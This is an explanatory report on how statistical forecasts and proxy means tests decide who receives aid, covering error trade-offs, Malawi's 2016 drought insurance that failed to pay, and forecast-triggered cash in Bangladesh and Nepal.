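# When Forecasts Decide Who Gets Aid: The Limits of Predictive Targeting and the Human Oversight It Needs

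## How a forecast becomes a decision about aid

Predictive targeting means using statistical or machine-learning models to help choose who gets aid. The models estimate things that nobody can observe in time, such as how much rain a district will get this season, how many of its people will run short of food in three months, or how much a family has to live on. Relief agencies such as the United Nations' World Food Programme (WFP) use these estimates, and so do governments that pay cash benefits to the poor. The estimates are attractive because a drought forecast can arrive before the harvest fails, and a few questions about a family's roof and livestock cost much less than a full record of what the family eats and spends.

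Before an estimate can direct money, somebody has to attach a rule to it. For example, a fund might pay out when forecast rainfall drops below a stated amount, or the 300 households with the worst scores might get a grant. The decision point is the step at which people use a prediction to decide where resources go. For a long time there was little evidence on how well that step worked. Spencer (2021), in *Humanitarian AI*, drew on interviews with more than 70 experts and judged the effectiveness of predictive analytics in humanitarian work unclear. She found that few agencies were sharing the results of their pilot projects.

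### Three decision points

Funders use predictions to decide whether to release money, agencies to decide which places to help first, and programmes to decide which households receive a payment.

Funds are released when a forecast or an index reaches a trigger, a threshold that the parties agree on in advance. A flood scheme might pay out when forecasters see at least a 50% chance that a river will overflow its banks within five days. Aid sent on the basis of a forecast, before a hazard has its full effect, is called anticipatory action. In *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, calls cash ahead of a disaster one of the most effective ways to reduce the impact, because families can buy food or medicine, repair a shelter or leave in time.

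A false alarm occurs when the forecast reaches the trigger but no disaster follows, and a missed event occurs when a disaster happens without the forecast reaching the trigger. Lowering the threshold reduces missed events but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Better forecasts can reduce both kinds of error, but people still have to decide how many wasted payouts are acceptable to avoid one unaided flood. The designers of forecast-based cash programs in Bangladesh and in Turkana, a county in northern Kenya, had to choose such a balance.

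To choose places, analysts give each district a risk score, which is a model's estimate of how likely or how severe need is there. The agency then funds districts in order, starting with the highest score, until the money runs out. This ranking treats everyone in a district alike, so a destitute family in a comparatively well-off district is excluded before anyone has looked at its circumstances, while a prosperous shopkeeper in the worst-hit district may remain eligible.

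Household ranking applies the same idea to families, usually within districts that an agency has already chosen. Not every programme uses all of these steps, but the losses compound in those that do. Suppose the trigger, the choice of districts and the household ranking each include 80% of the people who should get help, and their errors are independent. About 51% of those people would then receive aid.

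### From a survey to an appeal

The most familiar tool for ranking households for aid is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from observable traits such as housing and assets. Governments use it where many people farm or work informally and have no payslips.

The data come from a household survey. Interviewers ask a sample of families for a detailed account of what they consume, and they also note simple traits: the material of the roof, the number of children, a radio, two goats. Analysts then build the model. In the widely used version that Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) describe in *A poor means test?*, a study of nine African countries, they regress the logarithm of consumption on those traits:

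log(consumption) = b₀ + b₁ × (metal roof) + b₂ × (number of children) + … + error

Each b is a weight. Analysts choose the weights that make the predictions fit the surveyed families as closely as possible on average. The error term covers whatever the traits don't capture, such as a debt, a sick parent or a cousin who sends money from abroad. Two families with the same type of roof and the same number of children and goats get the same prediction, even if only one has enough to eat. No model can distinguish between families whose data are identical, a limit usually called irreducible uncertainty.

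Enumerators then visit the households that might join the programme, most of which were not in the survey, and record only the simple traits. The formula uses these traits to predict each household's consumption. The risk score is this prediction reversed, so that a higher score means a poorer household. A household qualifies for aid if its score is above the cut-off. Staff send the names of qualifying households to a bank or mobile-money company for payment, and more families can drop out at this stage because they lack an identity card or a working phone.

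A family that got nothing may appeal, if the programme allows it. Suppose the enumerator recorded a metal roof but the roof is thatch. Staff correct the entry, the score changes, and the family may get its grant. If every entry is right and the family is poor anyway, running the formula again gives the same score. Only an override can help then, which means a staff member decides to depart from the model's recommendation. That requires someone with the authority and the time to look at the case. Agencies had broadly promised to keep humans involved in such systems, yet in 2021 Spencer described human oversight as "far from guaranteed". Appeals are also more likely to reveal poor families who were missed than better-off families who received a grant, because the better-off families have a reason to keep quiet.

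### Two errors and one budget

Exclusion error is the percentage of people in need whom the method leaves out. Inclusion error is the percentage of people selected who are not in need by the chosen measure. The two percentages have different denominators, which is easy to forget when they appear side by side.

For example, a programme might have money for 300 grants and 1,000 households to choose from, 300 of them poor. Staff rank all the households by risk score and pay the top 300, of which 150 turn out to be poor. The other 150 poor households get nothing, so the exclusion error is 150 out of 300 poor households, or 50%. The other 150 grants go to households above the poverty line, so the inclusion error is 150 out of 300 grants, also 50%.

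The two error rates match because there are exactly as many grants as poor households. Each grant to a household that is not poor leaves one poor household without a grant, so the two counts of errors are equal, and both are divided by 300. This is true however good or bad the ranking is. If staff drew the 300 names by lot, they would reach about 90 poor households, and both error rates would be about 70%. An agency that reports both rates in such a case gives no more information than if it reported one.

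If the budget is halved to 150 grants, staff pay the top 150 households on the same list, and the result depends on where the poor households rank.

| Grants | Poor households with a grant | Exclusion error | Inclusion error | Households classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 150, half of them to the poor | 75 | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| 150, two-thirds of them to the poor | 100 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
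| 150, all of them to the poor | 150 | 50% | 0% | 85% |

If the top of the list is no purer than the rest of it, inclusion error stays at 50% and exclusion error climbs to 75%. A ranking that works better at the extreme end brings inclusion error down, and exclusion error still rises, to 67% in the third row. The general relation is

exclusion error = 1 − (grants ÷ poor households) × (1 − inclusion error)

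If a programme has half as many grants as there are poor households, its exclusion error, the share of poor households left out, can't fall below 50% whatever model it uses. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank volume (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), notes that exclusion errors are inevitable when the budget is too small for everyone in need, and that a poor person left out by mistake ends up exactly as badly off as one the programme had no money to serve. It adds that reducing inclusion errors under these conditions is a way to reduce exclusion errors, because each grant to a non-poor household uses money that could have gone to a poor one.

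### Why average accuracy misleads

The last column of the table gives accuracy, which counts a household as correct if it is poor and gets a grant or is non-poor and does not. This figure is nearly worthless here, though people often quote it for models. Halving the budget takes grants away from 75 poor households in the second row, yet accuracy stays at 70%. In the third row, 50 poor households lose their grants and accuracy rises. A rule that classed all 1,000 households as non-poor and gave no grants would also be right about 700 of them.

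Measures of overall fit have a related weakness, because much of a formula's apparent accuracy comes from easy cases, such as telling a family with a car and a concrete house from one with neither. The budget decision depends on households ranked close to number 300, whose scores may differ by far less than the model's ordinary error. If errors in log consumption follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a family with predicted consumption of $50 a month has roughly a two-in-three chance of actually consuming between $30 and $82. A cut-off at $51 would pay this family and refuse one with a prediction of $52, even though the predictions give almost no reason to favour one over the other.

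*A poor means test?*, written for the IMF in 2017, plots proxy means test scores against the actual consumption of surveyed households in Ethiopia and Nigeria. In both countries the relation was strong and positive, and most households that the scores classified as non-poor were non-poor. But the scores also misclassified 95% of Ethiopia's poor and 55% of Nigeria's as non-poor.

Much of this comes from how the formula works. Ordinary regression fits the average household, and its predictions vary less than actual consumption, so it tends to overestimate how well off the poorest families are. When very few predictions fall below the poverty line, the formula classifies very few households as poor. VoxEU's *Informational constraints on antipoverty programmes* proposes a "poverty-quantile regression", which fits the model at the poverty line instead of at the mean. It also reports that the standard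 test at least halved the inclusion error rate in most of the countries studied.

Better statistics can improve targeting only to a limited extent, however. Brown and colleagues simulated a budget large enough to end poverty if the government knew every household's true consumption. None of the targeting methods they tested brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its starting level. A basic income for everyone, or a simple scorecard of household demographics, worked as well as the more elaborate formulas, or almost as well.

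*Exclusion by design*, a paper from the International Labour Organization, calls the proxy means test inaccurate and arbitrary. It blames errors in the formula and the fieldwork, and surveys too infrequent to track changing incomes. A study for the Church of Sweden examined programmes and registries aimed at the poorest quarter or less of their intended group. It found exclusion errors ranging from 44% in Brazil's Bolsa Família to 97% in Rwanda's Vision 2020 Umurenge Programme. The error was 96% in Guatemala's Mi Bono Seguro, which uses a proxy means test.

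Those numbers are awful, but they can't be blamed on the formula alone. Rwanda's programme let communities choose the recipients, and Bolsa Família used a simple means test. In a review of targeting mechanisms, Devereux, Masset and Sabates-Wheeler conclude that accuracy depends mainly on how well an agency designs and implements its chosen method. The way errors are counted is also unreliable. Grosh and colleagues point out that a family that lost its income a few days before the survey counts as an exclusion error even though it has not yet applied for aid.

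### Where the cut-off comes from

A model ranks households, but people must decide how far down the ranking to pay. Under a quota, a programme that can afford 300 grants pays the 300 households with the highest risk scores, and a larger budget would move the cut-off without any change to the model. Under a fixed threshold, the programme pays every household whose predicted consumption falls below a poverty line, so the people who set the line determine the cut-off. The benchmarking chapter in Grosh and colleagues, which compares machine-learning models on proxy means test data, reports few sizeable differences between the models on standard measures of fit, but outcomes did differ between the quota and the threshold. Changing the payment rule may therefore affect outcomes more than replacing a regression with a newer algorithm.

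The choice between an absolute poverty line and a relative cut-off also affects how much errors in survey data matter. *A very poor means test?*, a paper from the French development research centre CERDI, finds that errors in reported consumption make a proxy means test look more accurate than it is when analysts judge it against an absolute poverty line. The errors barely change how households rank, so they have little effect when the cut-off is relative, such as the poorest 30%.

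Allocating aid also requires a judgement about whose poverty counts most. Grosh and colleagues describe an economy of ten people, four of them below the poverty line, and a programme that can serve two. It could pay the two poorest, one of them and one other person below the line, or only the other two below the line. Measured against the poverty line, all three versions have an exclusion error of 50% and an inclusion error of zero. Measured against the poorest 20%, both errors are 0% in the first version, 50% in the second and 100% in the third. Whoever chooses the measure therefore decides whether leaving out the two poorest people counts as a failure. Setting the size of the grant requires a similar judgement, since $12,000 could give 300 households $40 each or 600 households $20 each, and no risk score can determine which is better.

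Shrinking budgets have recently moved many cut-offs. Official aid from the main donor countries fell by 6.1% in real terms in 2024 and by a further 23.1% in 2025, to $174.3 billion, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The 2025 fall was the largest annual fall on record, and cuts by the United States made up three-quarters of it. Humanitarian aid from these donors to recipient countries and crises fell by 35.8%, to $15.5 billion. The OECD projected that total aid would fall by another 5.8% in 2026.

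The UN responded by narrowing its plans. In March 2025 its relief chief asked country teams to reset their priorities, and they started from the two highest levels, "extreme" and "catastrophic", on a five-level severity scale. OCHA's *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025) reports that the plans had aimed to help 178.7 million of the 298.9 million people in need, for $44 billion, while the urgent list covered 114.4 million, for $29.1 billion. By the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 households, and counting only aid under these plans, the share of people in need without help would have risen from 40% to 62%, even with flawless selection and full funding. OCHA attributes the change to the funding cuts, and for the regional refugee and migrant plans it stated that the original needs figures remained valid.

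The narrowing continued in 2026. OCHA counted 239 million people in need, aimed to assist 135 million and gave immediate priority to 87 million. It marked $23 billion of a $33 billion request as the most pressing. The World Food Programme (2026) plans to assist 91 million people in 2027 at a cost of just over $12 billion. The UN refugee agency has cut its request from $8.5 billion to $7.1 billion, in a budget that it says puts the most urgent needs first (Arab News, *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027*, 2026).

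Funding cuts also worsen the data used for the rankings. OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure* reports that funding shortfalls have eroded agencies' ability to collect and analyse reliable data on food security and nutrition. That same year, food agencies cut their target from 104 million people to 79.8 million. In Yemen, the system for tracking displaced people's locations stopped running in March 2025.

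## Malawi 2016: drought insurance that did not pay

A trigger applies to a whole region or country at once, so a single wrong input can leave millions of people without help. In 2015 the government of Malawi bought a drought insurance policy whose payout depended on a trigger, and the next harvest failed. The government, working with UN agencies and charities, estimated in May 2016 that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The insurer's model estimated that the drought had affected 20,594 people, and the policy paid nothing.

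The insurer belongs to African Risk Capacity (ARC), which the African Union set up in 2012 to help its member states cope with extreme weather. A government pays ARC a premium and is supposed to receive money after a bad season faster than it could raise any from donors. Speed matters because families who run out of food start selling their livestock and household goods, which leaves them poorer when the next season starts. Much of the public record of the Malawi case comes from *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), which is based on interviews with officials, farmers and ARC staff. Reeves wrote it for ActionAid, a charity that argues against this kind of insurance for poor countries.

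### From rainfall to a payout

Ordinary insurance pays after somebody inspects the damage. ARC sells index insurance, which pays according to a number, regardless of the actual loss. ARC's software, Africa RiskView, calculates that number in five steps.

1. Satellites provide an estimate of rainfall for each ten-day period of the growing season.
2. The software simulates a reference crop, which in Malawi was maize. It assumed that farmers sowed after a ten-day period with 20 mm of rain, that the soil absorbed 95% of the rain, and that up to 50 mm of any surplus remained available for the next ten days.
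3. It compares the available water with what maize needs at each stage of growth. The result is an index for the season, roughly the percentage of the crop's water needs that rain and soil supplied. A district counts as being in drought if its index falls below a benchmark, which for Malawi was the median of the previous five seasons.
4. For the districts in drought, the software uses fixed data on the population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the shortfall affects.
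5. It converts that number into a response cost, the estimated cost of helping those people. The policy pays if this cost exceeds an agreed threshold at the end of the season.

Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. The trigger was a response cost of $58.58 million, or about 1.39 million people affected, which works out at $42 per person. Above that level, by Reeves's calculation, the policy covered about 27% of the additional cost, up to a maximum of $30 million:

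payout ≈ 0.27 × (response cost − $58.58 million)

The plan expected a payout about once every five years.

### 20,594 people in the wrong part of the country

Malawi had few reserves when the drought came. Floods and drought had already damaged the 2015 harvest, leaving 2.8 million people short of food, and the relief effort had almost emptied the national grain store. The president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May the Malawi Vulnerability Assessment Committee, the body that estimates food needs, reported that 24 of the country's 28 districts were affected. Maize cost over 60% more than its three-year average for that time of year. In July the government put the cost of the response at $395 million, and $304 million of that was still unfunded.

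ARC had planned to pay Malawi in May if there was a serious drought, so that food distribution could start by August. But Africa RiskView estimated that only 20,594 people were affected, less than 2% of the number needed to trigger a payment. It placed all of them in Lilongwe and Dedza, two districts in the centre of the country. The committee's field studies had found the worst hunger in the south.

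Basis risk is the risk that an index doesn't match the real loss, so that a real disaster brings no payout. ARC staff told ActionAid that they had not expected it to be a problem at the national level, but Malawi had already experienced it. With support from Britain and the World Bank, the government had bought contracts for four years that were meant to pay when rainfall was low. They never paid, despite droughts, because the index was a national average and good rain in one region always offset drought in another. Officials told Reeves that because of this experience they had asked ARC for separate cover for different regions, but did not get it. According to ARC, the subject came up but the two sides never discussed it thoroughly.

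### Maize that ripened in 90 days

ARC began its investigation by rerunning the model with its original settings. It found that the software had worked as expected and that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges, as African Risk Capacity (2016) reported that November. Staff then surveyed households with researchers from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources. They found that the model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, while many farmers had switched to hybrid varieties that ripen in about 90 days. According to Reeves, these hybrids made up 60% of the maize planted.

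A mid-season dry spell lowers the index more for a fast-ripening crop than for a slow-ripening one. If maize needed the same amount of water in every ten-day period, and three periods in the middle of the season brought none, a 130-day crop would have enough water in 10 of its 13 periods, giving an index of 77%. A 90-day crop would have enough in only 6 of 9, giving an index of 67%. The real effect can be larger, because maize needs more water at some stages than at others and a fast-ripening crop is finished before later rain can help it. A lower index can also push a whole district below its benchmark, which adds its people to the count.

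Correcting the crop raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million. The table applies the policy's terms to each figure, at $42 per person.

| People affected | Response cost | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 20,594 (original result) | $0.9 million | None |
| 1.39 million (trigger) | $58.6 million | Payments start above this level |
| About 2.1 million (implied by the actual payout) | $88.6 million | $8.1 million |
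| 6.5 million (government estimate) | $273 million | $30 million, the maximum |

Even if the model had matched the government's estimate exactly, the insurance would have covered less than 8% of the $395 million response. The model's wrong assumption about the crop delayed an $8.1 million payout by several months, but the rest of the gap between the insurance and the need already existed when the government signed the policy.

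ARC and the government had chosen the model's settings together, and ARC said that nobody had data at the time showing that the crop had changed. Reeves doesn't find this very convincing, since the government and its donors had spent years urging farmers to plant hybrids. An interim analysis by ARC suggested that the error arose because the people setting up the model had concentrated on matching past droughts and paid less attention to current farming.

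The model may have matched the past fairly well. ARC calculated that the insurance would have paid $15.6 million for the 2014/15 season if Malawi had bought it a year earlier. Under the 2015/16 policy's terms, that payout implies that about 2.8 million people were affected, the same number the assessment committee found short of food after that harvest. Anyone who checked the model against the previous year would have had little reason to worry. Household poverty models, such as the one Togo used to allocate cash using phone records, can go out of date in the same way.

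### Why Malawi could not appeal

ARC confirmed to ActionAid that it had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay, so what happened between May and November is disputed. A senior official told Reeves that ARC's secretariat had refused a request for a review, so the government took its case to the board. In September the finance minister told a newspaper that ARC had agreed to pay $4 million. ARC said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop. In mid-November it announced a payout of $8.1 million under an amended policy.

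The money arrived in January 2017, eight months later than ARC had planned. The World Food Programme had wanted food in place before November, when the rains start to cut off remote areas.

Insurers have reasons for leaving out a review. If the payout depends only on an index that the customer can't influence, the customer gains nothing by taking more risks or exaggerating the damage. This protection matters when the body that reports the number of hungry people would also receive the money. A fixed rule also discourages bargaining. If a government can reopen a refusal, it has a reason to contest every close decision, and the insurer may want to contest payouts that look too generous. These disputes would delay payouts, and fast payment is the product's selling point.

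Reinsurers, firms that insure insurance companies, also had money at stake. They had taken on more than half of ARC's $192 million of drought risk for 2015/16, under policies with fixed triggers. In early November 2016 Germany, one of ARC's two main financial backers, insisted that the case must not set a precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions had not been met.

Reeves argues that the usual worry that insured customers will take more risks does not belong in a scheme meant to help poor people manage the climate. ActionAid would prefer a contingency fund with a trigger, partly funded by rich countries. Within an insurance scheme, Reeves favours a reserve for droughts the model misses, with a review process, and cites insurance for individual farmers, where such reserves have proved essential.

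The worry about risk-taking seems weak here, since it is hard to imagine a government neglecting its harvest for at most $30 million. Bargaining is a more serious objection, but it may have happened in Malawi even without a procedure. If the minister's account is right, the figure doubled between September and November while the press and campaigners were pushing for a payout. A written procedure could have set a deadline, specified what evidence counted, and limited the review to errors of fact, such as the type of maize, without changing the agreed trigger.

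### A wrong input or a weak model

African Risk Capacity (ARC) concluded that Africa RiskView is "a robust modelling platform" and that the crop data were at fault. It said that with corrected data, the model gave a reasonable picture of the situation on the ground. Reeves calls the model a black box that most of the people affected by its results have to take on trust. Government experts who worked with ARC had repeatedly asked for more training to understand it. In May 2017, six months after the announcement, ActionAid still could not find a detailed public analysis of what the model had calculated for Malawi.

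The corrected estimate was still less than a third of the government's. Some of the difference is a matter of definition, because Africa RiskView is designed to estimate only the effect of unusually low rainfall in the current season. It leaves out a family that is hungry because maize has become too expensive, or because last year's flood used up its savings. According to Reeves, ARC and the government could have tried to include the earlier drought, at extra expense. Correcting the crop data would not fix these omissions, which make the policy least useful when people have already been through a bad year.

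In a closed presentation before the payout, ARC was less confident than its later public statement suggests. It conceded that the sowing rule was risky and that high temperatures would have put the maize under more stress than the model estimated. It also lacked the information to account for the timing of dry spells. ARC blamed a "perfect storm" in which errors that usually cancel out had all gone in the same direction. It said it might have to consider a different kind of model if the corrections didn't produce a plausible figure. ARC had also found in an earlier test that switching to hybrid maize raised the estimated number of people affected, but not enough to reach the trigger. This makes it harder to accept the crop as the whole explanation.

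The World Bank note *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView* (Bavandi, 2017) partly tests the two accounts. Bavandi changed the model's inputs one at a time and then in combination, and recorded how far the estimated costs moved for maize in Malawi, millet in Niger and pasture in Mauritania. ARC's management asked for the review and ARC staff contributed to it, so it is not fully independent.

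In Bavandi's tests, the length of the growing season was the most influential input for Malawi, which supports ARC's diagnosis. The tests give less support to one of ActionAid's criticisms, Reeves's argument that a five-year benchmark made the drought look normal because most of those five years had been drier than the long-term average. Moving to a 10- or 15-year benchmark had a fairly small effect in Malawi compared with other changes. But the tests cover more than 30 years, so the benchmark could still have mattered a great deal in 2016.

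The note casts doubt on the model's robustness. In years with large losses, the average estimated cost for Malawi was $78 million, and a plausible change to a single input could move an estimate by as much as $115 million. One combination of settings that included 90-day maize lowered the estimate for 2010 by $60 million, while another with the same maize raised the estimate for a different year by $240 million. Bavandi found no clear bias in the combined results, so no simple adjustment would correct them.

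When the inputs varied together, about two-thirds of the estimates for bad years fell within $50 million, or roughly 60%, of the default figure. Under Malawi's policy, an estimate of $78 million would bring a payout of about $5 million. An estimate $50 million lower would bring nothing, and one $50 million higher would bring almost $19 million. So in a fairly typical bad year, ordinary disagreement about the inputs could decide whether Malawi was paid at all.

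Bavandi still considered the result "relatively positive", given how little reliable historical data there was. Commercial models of well-monitored regions have errors of at least 30% for rare events. Malawi's default estimates for past bad years also differed by only 13% on average from the losses national experts had agreed on. That fits ARC's claim that the errors usually cancel out, but a small average error over many years does little to help a country in a year when the errors don't cancel out.

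The tests measured the model's precision (how much its output moves when the inputs change) but not its accuracy (how close the output is to what happened). They therefore can't settle ActionAid's complaint about food prices, which were not among the inputs Bavandi varied. On this evidence, ARC identified the most important wrong input but had less reason to be reassured about the model than it claimed. If one setting can move the estimate by more than the average loss in a bad year, somebody has to check that setting before every season.

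### What changed after 2016

Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season, but it later returned to ARC. The best evidence on what ARC had changed by then is *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the British government. Ward and colleagues examined payouts to 11 countries between 2020 and 2023 and visited Malawi, Madagascar and Mauritania. The study doesn't cover ARC's payouts after the 2024 El Niño drought, so it can't show whether they were any faster.

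The inputs for Malawi later improved. ARC provided more training, and the model now divides the country into zones, each with similar farming conditions throughout, much as officials had wanted before the drought. People interviewed in Malawi credited the zones with much better results, but still complained that data were missing and that the model was complicated.

Confidence was much lower in Mauritania. Officials there had insisted on a written statement that the country would do its own analysis and could appeal to ARC if the results differed. One told the evaluators, "we are at the mercy of ARC". Ward and colleagues repeated an earlier recommendation that ARC commission a fundamental outside review of its drought model.

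In 2019 ARC also adopted principles for basis risk, under which it will pay if an independent assessment confirms a drought that the model missed. It aims to do so within four weeks. The principles were tested in 2021, when a rainfall dataset from the US weather agency NOAA declined in quality and the model missed a severe drought that other satellite estimates and ground stations had detected. The fault affected policies held by Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Niger. ARC did pay, but after long delays while NOAA confirmed the problem and ARC persuaded its reinsurers to contribute. Checking only the crop assumptions would not have caught this failure, because the fault was in the rainfall data, which had been sound in Malawi in 2016.

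Payments were still slow. ARC aims to pay within 30 days of a trigger. For 16 drought payouts, Ward and colleagues found a median of 116 days between the end of the season and the payment. Excluding cases where the model had missed a drought, the median was still 68 days. Much of the remaining delay came from ARC's own checks, which are meant to ensure the money reaches people in need. A government must submit a detailed spending plan, and approval took about 60 days from the first draft. Ward and colleagues recommended approving more of the plan before a drought and adopting a faster standard procedure for basis risk.

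Much of the delay in Malawi's next payout came after the insurer had paid. In May 2022 ARC told the government to expect money, and on 23 June it paid $14.2 million. The first families received help in November, about when aid would normally have come in a comparable crisis, and some areas waited until December. District councils used different methods to choose recipients, and officials had to stop the programme in some places because of favouritism. Maize prices had risen sharply by the time it restarted, so the government replaced some of the planned cash with food. Some areas were still waiting for that food in December 2023.

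## Bangladesh and Turkana: cash released by a forecast threshold

Malawi's drought insurance was supposed to pay after the season ended, when the harvest had already failed. Anticipatory action is meant to bring help sooner. People still decide how bad a forecast must be to justify spending money, but they decide months ahead, before the season starts. The agencies and their funder agree on which forecast to follow, what forecast level will trigger the money, how much to release and what each agency will do with it. Once the season begins, staff mainly check whether the forecast has reached the trigger.

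Acting ahead of hazards is still a small part of the aid system. In 2025 agencies did so in 54 countries, reaching over 9.6 million people with about $120 million. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) puts such spending at less than 0.5% of humanitarian funding. In 2024 a negotiating group of donors and agencies called on donors to aim for at least 5% of their humanitarian budgets, but most of that increase hasn't happened.

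### Two triggers on one river

In 2020, the UN set up one of the best-studied schemes, which covered the Jamuna, a stretch of the Brahmaputra in northern Bangladesh. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) paid for it. The plan, which appears in Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), relied on forecasts for a single river gauge, at Bahadurabad, and had two stages.

1. Readiness: forecasters see more than a 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the river's flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days. A flow that high occurs about once in five years. Agencies then choose the places to help, phone families and check their payment accounts.
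2. Activation: Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre predicts, up to five days ahead, that the water will rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level, to 20.35 metres. Agencies then send the cash.

The ten-day forecast could come from the national centre or from GloFAS, a European flood forecasting system. According to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, GloFAS was the only openly available model that covered ten days and could predict whether the flow would stay high for three consecutive days. A ten-day forecast is less certain than a five-day one, but phoning families takes days and costs little, so it makes sense to start on weaker evidence.

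The designers knew that the two triggers didn't always agree. In about 40% of past cases, a readiness alarm led to an activation. In 30% no activation followed the alarm, and in the remaining 30% the activation trigger would have come without a readiness alarm. If these are shares of all past cases, three in seven activations would have come without the extra notice. That would have hurt some of the poorest people most, because the Red Cross's plan to have volunteers find families who had no mobile money or were missing from existing lists depended on the readiness stage.

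CERF set aside $5.34 million to give 61,500 households 4,500 taka (about $53) each, protect livestock and seeds, and provide health services and hygiene kits for women and girls. If the season ended without an activation, the agencies had to return any unspent money.

### July 2020: who got the cash

The UN's relief chief approved the plan on 26 June 2020. Eight days later, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the forecast reached the readiness trigger, which automatically released money to the agencies. The plan was activated on 11 July, and WFP sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the flood was predicted to peak at the gauge. After the severe floods of 2019, cash from the same fund had arrived about 100 days after the peak.

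The flood was one of the highest and longest in decades, so the forecast was right. WFP targeted 40,000 households and reached 38,000 of them by phone, but it paid only 23,434. To save time, it had hired a single mobile-money company, bKash, and it left out households that didn't have an active, correctly reported account there. A poor family on the right list and in the flood's path could miss the payment because it had changed its SIM card.

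In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) used this exclusion to measure the cash's effects. They compared 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment with 2,235 households on the same lists that had no working bKash account. Interviewers phoned both groups 10 to 12 weeks after the transfer, before conventional relief would normally have arrived.

The paid families had done a little more to prepare. About 21% had moved livestock to safety, compared with 17% of the unpaid families, and they were also more likely to have moved people and bought food before the peak. They lost somewhat fewer animals. In 84% of the paid households, the children had eaten three meals the day before the interview, compared with 80% of the others. Average life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 2.4 in the paid group and 2.0 in the unpaid group. The index of adult diets showed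 no clear difference at that point. A smaller survey five months after the transfer did show one, but the gap in children's meals had closed by then.

In the later survey, 29% of households that received no cash recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Households that received cash were 62% less likely to report this. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), put the reduction at 36%. The cash very probably reduced hunger, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because the two estimates differ so much and the 62% relies on five-month-old memories.

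The comparison has other weaknesses. A family that keeps its mobile account working may also be better organised in ways that help in a flood, and the paid group did have slightly more schooling. Pople and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people with no schooling and found similar effects on welfare, but the effects on preparation and asset losses were no longer statistically significant. They had no data on families' incomes or assets before the flood. They also couldn't tell whether families prepared because they had money or because a sudden payment warned them that a flood was coming. But 12% of the supposedly unpaid group said they had received WFP cash, which would make the measured effects too small.

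### Early cash against late cash

Because WFP could not pay everyone, the 2020 study compared early cash with no cash. An agency with a fixed budget also needs to know whether the same payment does more good early or late. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues tested this in *Fast Action for Floods* (2025), using randomised trials of WFP programmes in Nepal in 2022 and on the Jamuna in 2024. They assigned 138 Nepalese villages and 300 Bangladeshi villages to receive cash either within days of a flood trigger or after a longer wait. The late payment came about six weeks after the flood peak in Nepal and a month after it in Bangladesh, where a third group waited two months.

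The 2024 Bangladesh activation was the largest so far for a fast-moving hazard, according to ReliefWeb, OCHA's information site. Alhassan reports that CERF allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the flood alert on 4 July, and that about 430,000 people were helped. WFP's slides in the Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025) put the number at 478,140. WFP had registered 500,000 households in advance, which removed much of the last-minute checking that had slowed payments in 2020. Christian and colleagues date the flood peak to 6 July, two days after the first payments. They give both 18 June and 4 July as the trigger date, so it is hard to tell how much warning the forecast provided.

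A few weeks after the flood, when only the early group had been paid, its households scored 2.4% higher than the late group on a measure of diet across the two countries. They were also less likely to cut meals or resort to similar measures, and they scored lower on symptoms of anxiety and depression. In Bangladesh, the diet measure showed no significant gain, but the early group had borrowed 17% less than the late group.

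The late group did not overtake the early one after getting its own cash. The two groups had similar diets and mental health at the second survey, although the late group had been paid much more recently. In Bangladesh the early group was still eating better than families who had not yet received anything. By the final survey nearly all the differences had gone. Early payment therefore gave families a better few weeks with no visible harm later, which is a real gain but a smaller one than some enthusiasts for anticipatory action suggest.

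The trials are better evidence for speed than for forecasting. In Nepal the trigger came on 8 October, the river peaked on 9 October and payments began on 11 October, so families in the "anticipatory" group got their money after the peak. Neither country's trial tested payments triggered by a confirmed flood and made within days. Such payments might provide most of the same benefit with hardly any false alarms. Christian and colleagues also selected both groups before the flood, so the trials couldn't measure how many unaffected families a forecast would include or how many affected ones it would miss.

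Cash that arrives before a flood has an advantage over even the fastest relief payment, because a family can move its goats only while there is still dry ground to cross. A randomised trial in northeast Nigeria gives some support for this. Burke, Balana and Clingain, in *Acting before disaster strikes*, found that families paid before a flood took more precautions and invested more in productive assets than families paid after its peak. Food security improved in both groups compared with before the transfers. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has planned a larger trial for 2026, covering over 100,000 families around Gaibandha, on the Jamuna, The Xylom reports.

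### When the flood came first or went elsewhere

The Jamuna suits this kind of scheme unusually well because it is a huge river, Bangladesh has studied it for decades, and high water upstream takes days to travel down. Even there, one gauge can't capture conditions in every village. Satellite images from 2020 show that the flood peaked at different times in different places, from mid-July to the beginning of August. In the unpaid group, 87% of households reported water at or above floor level, so about one in eight families in places WFP had selected for aid largely escaped the flood.

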